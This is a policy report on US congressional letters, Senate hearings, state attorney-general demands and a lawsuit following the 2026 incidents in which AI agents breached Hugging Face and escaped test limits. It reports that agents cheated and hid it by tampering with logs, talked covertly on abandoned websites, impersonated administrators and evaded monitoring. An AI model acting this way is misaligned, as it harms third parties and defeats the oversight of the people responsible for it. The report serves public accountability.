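### The follow-up to the British tests

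On October 23 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published separate analyses of the incident in the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. At the time, the institute gave models internet access in hacking tests as standard practice, but it no longer does.

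AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, including a failure to respect limits, contributed to the incident. It also treated secure test environments as essential whether or not a model behaves as expected. That is a sounder position than Anthropic's July attempt to weigh alignment failures against security failures.

The institute had run these tests itself and held the records, so it could reach its own view without a summary from the developer. The public still depends on Anthropic's account for six of the seven runs in the company's four incidents.

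### OpenAI after September 2

OpenAI is not known to have released its logs after September 2, and it is unclear whether its later publications resolved any of the nine points in Casar's letter to Altman, which Casar's office published. Some of those points need only a short statement, such as the prototype's level under the Preparedness Framework or the name of any government agency that OpenAI informed. Others, such as a count of boundary crossings over a year, would require a search like Anthropic's.

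Anthropic provided some evidence about the Hugging Face attack by building a simplified simulation of it. The simulation included a message board of notes from other agents and gave models a task they could not complete honestly. Anthropic kept the technical steps easy so that the test would measure the models' willingness more than their skill.

None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the test attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). The result fits OpenAI's finding about its own training, but the simulation left out much of the original setting and tested only Anthropic's models.

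### Questions whose status changed

None of the 23 questions to OpenAI is known to have changed status. Three of the 17 questions to Anthropic changed status, as did one request that Casar added on September 2.

| Question to Anthropic | Status on September 2 | Later status | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13. Other incidents, including whether the three were the only ones | Partly answered | Answered | They were not: Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September and reported others in October |
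| 15. Attempts to obtain money | Not determinable | Partly answered | Methods named and failure confirmed; no assessment of how close each attempt came |
| 16. Evidence beyond transcripts | Partly answered | Answered | Results of the re-runs and interpretability work published |
| Casar's added request for a detailed report | Newly asked | Partly answered | Assessment and experimental results published; no METR findings or fully dated timeline |

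## Senate and state inquiries, and the hearing Altman declined

Between early August and the end of September 2026, 15 state attorneys general and three senators also wrote to OpenAI about the July attack, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. None of the letters went to Anthropic. Some of these officials had powers that House Democrats Casar and Matsui lacked. OpenAI's known public replies referred to the report it had already published on August 26, and it is unclear whether the company gave any of these officials more than it gave the House members.

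### The state attorneys general

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other state attorneys general sent Altman a letter dated August 3, a week before the House members wrote to him. The others included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri.

They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records but put no questions to it. They warned that a court could penalise the company in any litigation if it failed to keep them. The categories cover much of what the House members later asked about, including how OpenAI discovered the attack, earlier break-ins by its models, and the notes that an agent had reportedly left about escaping the company's constraints. The categories also include any concerns or recommendations about safeguards for testing, which could show whether anyone had warned of the danger.

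The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. That condition matters because a permanent halt would have left OpenAI knowing less about how dangerous its models were. OpenAI's later account of July supports the request, since agents were back on the internet within about a day of the hacking tests resuming.

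A demand to preserve records produces no information by itself, but attorneys general can also compel a company to hand records over. They enforce state consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they wrote that OpenAI may have broken them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026) reported in June that a group of attorneys general had served OpenAI with a subpoena in another investigation. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) says that investigation involved 42 attorneys general and concerned user safety, data practices and child protection. It began a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the attack.

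It is unclear whether OpenAI replied to the August letter or whether the 15 states later issued subpoenas. Florida, one of the 15, was already suing OpenAI and Altman. On September 28 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

### Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee on Disaster Management, the District of Columbia and Census. In a September 9 letter to Altman, he opened an investigation and set an October 1 deadline for a wide range of documents and answers to 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

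Hawley's complaints resembled those Casar had made a week earlier. He called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once staff knew that agents were misbehaving, and objected that the company had redacted important details from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he also faulted OpenAI for giving the outside investigators too little to work with. His letter also cited recent warnings from AI researchers that the technology could kill everyone.

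Hawley's document request went further than the House letters, which had mostly asked for explanations and for logs of what the agents did. He asked for internal communications and for the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. Internal messages are the better source on some of the points that OpenAI's report left open. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* identified two: who authorised the restart of testing in July, and who heard about the agents' message board from the team that noticed it in May.

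In a brief public response, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. OpenAI had answered the House members in much the same way on August 31. That answer works less well for Hawley, who had read the report and was asking for what it left out. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent him anything more by October 1 or whether he later sought a subpoena.

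Evans was also responding to Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who had asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. That information would not necessarily have become public.

On the date of Hawley's letter, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. According to The Next Web, the rules it wanted included a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. That duty would presumably have covered the events of May and June, which OpenAI did not disclose until August.

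### Blumenthal's questions about the audit

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on September 9. He asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24.

Blumenthal was responding to researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate. He wrote that the agents may have impersonated the site's administrators and that they had used anonymity tools to hide their activity. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June, and Blumenthal asked why the company had not said so. Reuters separately reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites in the same way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

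The discovery strengthened an existing complaint about the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had given the investigators data for only a limited period, whether it had refused them anything, and whether they had seen all the prompts and the records of how the agents were run. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that the data covered a single week. METR's report gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13. His objection still applies, because if OpenAI knew of the German site by June, some of the activity there probably took place before the period the data covered.

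Blumenthal also asked OpenAI to list and describe every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. His wording sets a clearer threshold than the House members' question about boundary crossings. It would also be harder to pad a list of descriptions with trivial cases than to pad a bare count.

In two other questions, he asked how technical changes to GPT-6 Astra would affect records of its reasoning. OpenAI, which released the model on September 3, had called it "less monitorable". The changes apparently let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. If so, even complete logs of a future incident could contain less information about why the agents acted as they did.

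As a member of the Senate minority, Blumenthal had no more power than Casar to compel a reply. It is unclear whether he got one.

### The September 30 hearing

Hawley's subcommittee met on the afternoon of September 30 for a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". OpenAI's answers were due the next day, so senators may not have had any documents from the company to ask about.

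*Rogue AI* (2026), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official page for the hearing, lists Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm. The fifth witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All five testified under oath, and none worked for an AI developer at the time.

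#### Testimony on the incident

Painter was the witness closest to the evidence, since METR had examined OpenAI's transcripts. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter said that agents had worked out how to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He described the break-in at Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of that effort.

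This largely repeated METR's August report. The hearing put the findings on the congressional record but could not fill the gaps left by OpenAI's limits on the investigation. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter called for more public disclosure of what advanced models can do and of incidents involving them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public.

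Hobbhahn's testimony was relevant to the value of the logs. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not English and not fully understandable. Developers could train other models to translate it, but he thought this a brittle solution. He recommended that developers preserve readable reasoning and accept independent evaluation throughout development, including while they use a model internally.

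Kokotajlo described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. The House members had asked both companies about the same prospect, and neither had answered directly.

In Gaudette's main example, an attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but failed because the utility had changed the default ones. Because a person was behind the attack, it shows what AI can add to ordinary hacking, but not how agents behave when nobody has asked them to attack.

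#### Who should pay for the damage

Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Taken literally, that is strict liability, under which a victim only has to show that the product caused the harm. But the bill he had announced the day before was narrower. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

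To prove recklessness, a victim would have to show what the company knew and how it responded. For OpenAI, that means evidence about the warnings in May and June, much of which only the company holds. Those records would matter less to winning a case under strict liability.

Ohm favoured strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He thought negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws could already apply to some cases, but expected years of confusing court decisions unless legislators passed new laws. He said criminal law is harder to apply because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and their drafters had human offenders in mind.

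Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party. On September 29 President Trump had met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Kim said at the hearing that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

#### Competition with China

Several senators worried that strict rules would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, made a similar argument. Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, also feared that the United States would be at a competitive disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits.

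Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run loose. That is a fair reason to expect Beijing to want control over its own systems, but it does not mean China would develop them more slowly.

This dispute was about the pace of future development, so it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should account for an attack that had already happened. OpenAI could brief Congress confidentially without pausing its work or publishing anything that Chinese developers could use.

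#### Altman's absence

Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation.

Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and Altman was at an OpenAI conference in San Francisco the day before the hearing. These facts explain his absence better than they explain why OpenAI sent no one. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was due to meet Trump in Washington on September 29. But it is unclear whether OpenAI offered a substitute or whether Hawley would have accepted one. Private meetings also do not replace public testimony under oath.

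Accounts of the hearing by Roll Call and Liu mention an invitation only to Altman. It is unclear whether Hawley also invited Amodei.

### What a chairman could do that the House members could not

As a subcommittee chairman in the majority party, Hawley could open an official investigation, call a hearing and question witnesses under oath. Casar and Matsui could not do any of these without Republican help. Hawley might also have been able to obtain a subpoena, because Senate committees and subcommittees can issue them under rules that each committee sets.

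But Hawley relied on an invitation to bring Altman to the hearing, and his 16 questions had no legal force. As The Next Web pointed out, companies often respond to congressional letters with documents that answer nothing. Hawley's main advantage over the House members was that he could more credibly threaten a subpoena, but even that depended on other senators. Some Republicans on his subcommittee seemed more concerned about China than about OpenAI's conduct, so he might have needed Democratic votes to win a contested subpoena.

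### The lawsuit

A lawsuit offers another route to OpenAI's records. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI's main company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. LASST seeks no damages, only a court order forbidding OpenAI from doing so again, directly or through its agents.

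OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California law in force since January 2026 denies that defense to companies that developed or used the AI system. The law does not remove the need to prove knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which will be difficult to establish if, as OpenAI maintains, its staff did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20. The earlier alerts are LASST's best evidence that staff should have known agents were escaping.

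LASST must also show that the attack harmed LASST itself, since it is not the company the agents broke into. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

If the case survives these challenges, it could reach discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That could give LASST internal messages and logs that OpenAI has withheld from Congress, although courts often allow companies to keep such material confidential. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri acknowledged that the attack was "a serious incident" but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". The status of the case since early October is unclear.

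## Whether House committees heard Altman or Amodei

On August 10, the day the members sent their questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, 19 House Democrats also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest American AI companies. Almost four months later, neither Altman nor Amodei is known to have testified about the July incidents at a House hearing. House subcommittees held one hearing on AI-enabled attacks on December 2 and planned another for December 10, but the named witnesses included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

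### The letter to Johnson

Casar led the letter with Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Nineteen members signed it, including Casar and Ramirez, but Matsui did not. The two leaders' press releases count the same 19 people differently. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) counts 18 members besides Casar, and the release from the Office of Rep. Delia Ramirez (2026) counts 17 besides the two leaders.

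The signatories wanted the chief executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to explain the dangers. The Office of Rep. Casar published the full text. In it, the signatories said Americans deserved to know what had caused the incidents, what failures or "potential negligence" had led to them and what regulation would prevent more. They did not name Altman or Amodei or propose a date, and they left Johnson to work out the details with "the committees of jurisdiction".

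The letter was less precise than the ones to the companies. It said that Anthropic's models had "left the testing environment", which blurs a distinction the members kept in their letter to Amodei. It also raised the prospect of mass unemployment from AI. That is a legitimate subject, but a hearing on both jobs and the break-ins would have left little time for either under the five-minute rule.

### Johnson's position

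Johnson is not known to have replied publicly to the letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, saw no sign on the day the letter was sent that he had moved towards holding hearings. Johnson had already met Altman in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing and not to require government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting "very good" and productive, and spoke of a light-touch framework.

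Johnson's later comments were about regulation, not hearings. In two television interviews on September 13, he said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety and that the companies could halt their work at any time. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He argued that the companies disagreed about what the rules should be, that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than they were to understand the technology, and that the United States must not lose its lead over China. He proposed a meeting between President Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes him as playing down his own role in favour of a "partnership" with the industry.

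These arguments are much weaker against holding a hearing than against passing a law quickly, because a hearing would not have restricted any company or slowed any research. If members of Congress know less than the companies, questioning the companies is one of the main ways to learn. Johnson may still have seen hearings as a first step towards rules he opposed, because the letter asked for testimony on what regulation was needed.

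The meeting the Speaker had proposed took place at the White House on September 29. That morning he told CNBC that he hoped AI safeguards would be voluntary (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026). He then had lunch with Trump, several cabinet members and a group of executives that included Amodei (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The lunch was private and came seven weeks after Casar's letter asking the Speaker to arrange for Amodei to testify publicly.

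Afterwards Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. His office published his full remarks as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He recalled that a House task force had spent most of 2024 on AI policy, and said fast progress had since made much of that work obsolete. He praised the executives for signing voluntary commitments to internal controls and to internal and external review, and said they would provide oversight and transparency.

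The gaps in the companies' voluntary disclosures since July give some reason to doubt that this is enough. For example, a committee could have asked OpenAI directly about the risk level for its prototype, or Anthropic about its count of boundary crossings.

### The request for a private briefing

Ramirez had already tried a less public route. On July 31, she and Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing on the attack on Hugging Face. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the letter.

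Ogles and Ramirez were concerned that OpenAI's models had overcome the controls on them and that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also raised a problem that the August 10 letters largely left out. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop defenders from using it to investigate an attack, so a company that tightens its filters after an incident may make it harder for the next victim to investigate.

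The letter contained no numbered questions, deadline or request for logs. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), the members' August 3 announcement, says they wanted the briefing as soon as possible. They did not ask Anthropic for a briefing, although it had announced its three incidents the day before they wrote.

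It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing, and no public account of one is known. This is weak evidence that it did not happen, because such meetings are usually private. The public learned from an Axios exclusive, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), that the two companies had briefed the same committee's staff in April on their new models' hacking abilities. OpenAI also said in September that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties, and one of those could have been the briefing.

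Ramirez co-led the letter to Johnson ten days later, which suggests that she wanted more than a private meeting. Ogles did not sign that letter, but his request still matters because he was a subcommittee chair in the majority party and could have followed it with a public hearing on the attack.

### The hearings the House held

The table lists the House hearings closest to the subject, from the year before the letter to Johnson through the end of 2026. The last column covers company witnesses, whether chief executives or other employees.

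| Date | House panel | Subject | Witnesses named | From OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | Homeland Security Committee | AI and cybersecurity, including Chinese hackers' use of Claude | Invited: Amodei, Thomas Kurian (Google Cloud), Eddy Zervigon (Quantum Xchange) | Amodei invited |
| June 4, 2026 | Homeland Security cybersecurity subcommittee | How advanced models and agents affect cybersecurity | Included Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security) and Matthew Guariglia | None among those named |
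| December 2, 2026 | Two Oversight subcommittees | Responding to AI-enabled cyber incidents | Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Morgan Plummer (Americans for Responsible Innovation), Nicholas Leiserson (Institute for Security and Technology), Sam Rubin (Palo Alto Networks) | None among those named |
| December 10, 2026 (planned) | Homeland Security cybersecurity subcommittee | Advanced AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident | Rob Lee (Dragos), Stacy O'Mara (Armadin), Tatyana Bolton (Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition), Aya Ibrahim (AI Now Institute) | None listed |

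This section relies on official notices and press reports for individual hearings, not every committee's complete calendar, so an appearance before another panel with an interest in AI, such as Energy and Commerce, Science or Judiciary, remains possible. A public appearance by Altman or Amodei would probably have attracted wide coverage, but testimony by a less prominent employee might not have.

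*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) documents the June hearing, at which the subcommittee examined the risks of AI agents. The hearing took place a week or two after OpenAI staff first noticed the message board, which the company did not disclose until August.

#### The December 2 hearing

The House Oversight Committee's official notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), lists the time and the two subcommittees but no witnesses. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* lists the four witnesses in the table.

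It was the closest the House came to the hearing Casar had requested, and it covered some of the same topics. Members discussed a series of break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They heard from independent experts, as the letter to Johnson had asked, but none of the four witnesses had firsthand knowledge of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic had known or decided.

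Chilson argued in his testimony that the Hugging Face attack and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. OpenAI's own report supports him, since it describes staff giving agents shared login details and restarting the tests in July. Only the company could have explained who made those decisions and why.

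Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, similarly said that companies that left gaps in their own systems could not claim their models were too strong to control. Frost and Chilson thus largely agreed about who was responsible. The main disagreement at the hearing was whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before anyone wrote new ones. He pointed to laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers, and warned that a rule that took two or three years to develop might be out of date by the time it took effect. Derek Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, noted that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, but in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break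 in. The article mistakenly says that Anthropic's models took part in the Hugging Face attack, which only OpenAI's models carried out.

Chilson proposed using the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can already investigate how developers secure their data. He said a clearly defined duty to take reasonable precautions could be added if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. Plummer wanted Congress to go further and require safety tests before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators.

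Leiserson worried that the government might not hear about incidents at all. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the government had not fully put it into effect. Without it, he said, reports might arrive only "in some soda straw way". One of Casar's unanswered questions was whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the attack. Even if fully in effect, the 2022 law might not cover an AI developer's failed test, because it applies to critical infrastructure.

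#### The hearing planned for December 10

The subcommittee that Ogles chairs, with Ramirez as its senior Democrat, will hold the next hearing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, the hearing will examine advanced AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The listed witnesses come from security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. The subcommittee could still add a witness, but the stated subject is preparation for a future emergency rather than the events of July.

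### The invitation to Amodei in 2025

The House had moved faster on an earlier case. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code in a large spying campaign. Later that month Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Amodei asking him to testify on December 17. Two subcommittee chairs, Ogles and Josh Brecheen, also signed the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, the committee also invited the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, and gave all three until December 3 to confirm.

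Quantum Xchange said its chief executive, Zervigon, planned to attend. Anthropic and Google had not responded when Axios published its report. The invitation does not establish that Amodei has ever testified to the House about a hacking incident, because companies often send a more specialised employee in the chief executive's place. He testified before the Senate in July 2023.

The invitation shows that a House committee chair can ask an AI company's chief executive to testify within weeks of a disclosure, without the Speaker arranging it. Garbarino and Ogles still held their posts in the summer of 2026, but no similar invitation to Altman or Amodei about the July incidents is known.

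One possible reason is who the attacker was. The Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* quotes Garbarino as writing that the 2025 campaign mattered because it showed what a state-sponsored attacker could do, even against a provider with strong safeguards. In that case Anthropic was partly a victim, and its testimony would have helped Congress understand a foreign threat. In July 2026 there was no foreign attacker, and a hearing would have examined the companies' own mistakes.

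Another episode fits this explanation. According to White, shortly before the December 2 hearing, two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for 12 hours about possible national-security risks at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy. The House could therefore get lengthy answers from the head of a major AI company when House leaders treated the matter as urgent. Two cases are not enough to prove a pattern, however, and any Congress would be interested in suspected espionage.

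### Why neither man testified

The hearings that some Democrats wanted did not happen, mostly because Republicans controlled the schedule and did not call them. It is less clear whether Altman and Amodei would have come. Liu reported that Altman declined to attend the Senate hearing on September 30, but a subpoena from a House committee would have been harder to refuse than an invitation.

To make matters worse, the House was about to begin a six-week recess in September, according to Raw Story's *House members beg Mike Johnson to cancel lengthy recess* (2026). Axios reported on September 11 that members were urging Johnson to cancel it because of the risks of AI. Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026) reported that by September 17, 107 House Democrats had asked him to do so and to hold votes on AI safeguards. That was more than five times as many as had signed the earlier letter, though that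 letter was about hearings rather than votes. Johnson said he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution".

The recess does not fully explain the lack of a hearing on the AI incidents, because committees were working before it began. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on September 2 about state and local bans on natural gas, and two on September 15, one about the cost of chemotherapy pills and the other about fraud in homelessness services. It could have examined the AI incidents on one of those dates. OpenAI had published its long technical report on August 26, so members would have had plenty to ask about.

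Some Republicans were interested in the risks of AI. According to Billy House's *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (2026), Garbarino issued a report in September that warned of possible AI-driven attacks. But this interest did not lead to public questioning of OpenAI or Anthropic.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Much of the House's response to the incidents was legislation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that the bill would let the government restrict or shut down a risky model.

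The bill would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the developer to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The power to order a shutdown would have done little about the attack itself. OpenAI's staff did not connect their own models to it until a week after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems, and the government cannot shut down a model that nobody has identified. The theft of test material from one company also probably would not have counted as a threat to human life or the economy. The power might be more useful in a longer or more destructive incident, especially if the developer refused to act, but it would depend on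 monitoring and prompt reporting.

A second proposal from the same week addressed part of that weakness. Six House members from both parties wanted developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Outside auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on its hacking tests, or that nobody had properly checked Irregular's connection to the internet.

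In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had signed the letter to OpenAI, sought to add containment requirements to another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. It is unclear whether the committee held that vote, or how far the AI Kill Switch Act advanced in committee.

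A bill can give a committee a reason to call witnesses from the companies it would affect, but no committee is known to have called Altman or Amodei because of these bills. The AI Kill Switch Act was not the stated subject of either December hearing. The drawback of introducing bills first is that members were proposing remedies before they had established, for example, why OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

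### The next Congress

At the December 2 hearing, a month after the midterm elections, Democrats spoke like an incoming majority. They promised to investigate AI companies when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and to place new legal limits on them, according to Derek Johnson. They said they would examine how companies secure their systems when testing models with advanced hacking abilities, since the central failure in July was in that security.

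With a House majority, Democrats would chair the committees. If they stayed united, they could follow up on the August letters with hearings and subpoenas without Republican votes. Ramirez would be an obvious candidate to chair the cybersecurity subcommittee. Casar would still need the support of a chair or a committee majority to turn his unanswered questions into binding demands.

The promises on December 2 were general. The members quoted from the hearing did not name Altman or Amodei as future witnesses or say they would demand the logs. An investigation of the industry's security practices could include both, but could also focus on newer incidents at other companies.

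Any bill that Congress has not passed by January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That applies to the AI Kill Switch Act and to the SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal that two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November. The SAFE AI Act would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose how they use AI to carry out research and development autonomously. Companies that violated it would face civil penalties.

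Those duties match two subjects on which the House members' questions went at least partly unanswered: OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework and both companies' pursuit of self-improving AI. Such a law would require a company to disclose at least some of that information even if no committee called its chief executive to testify.
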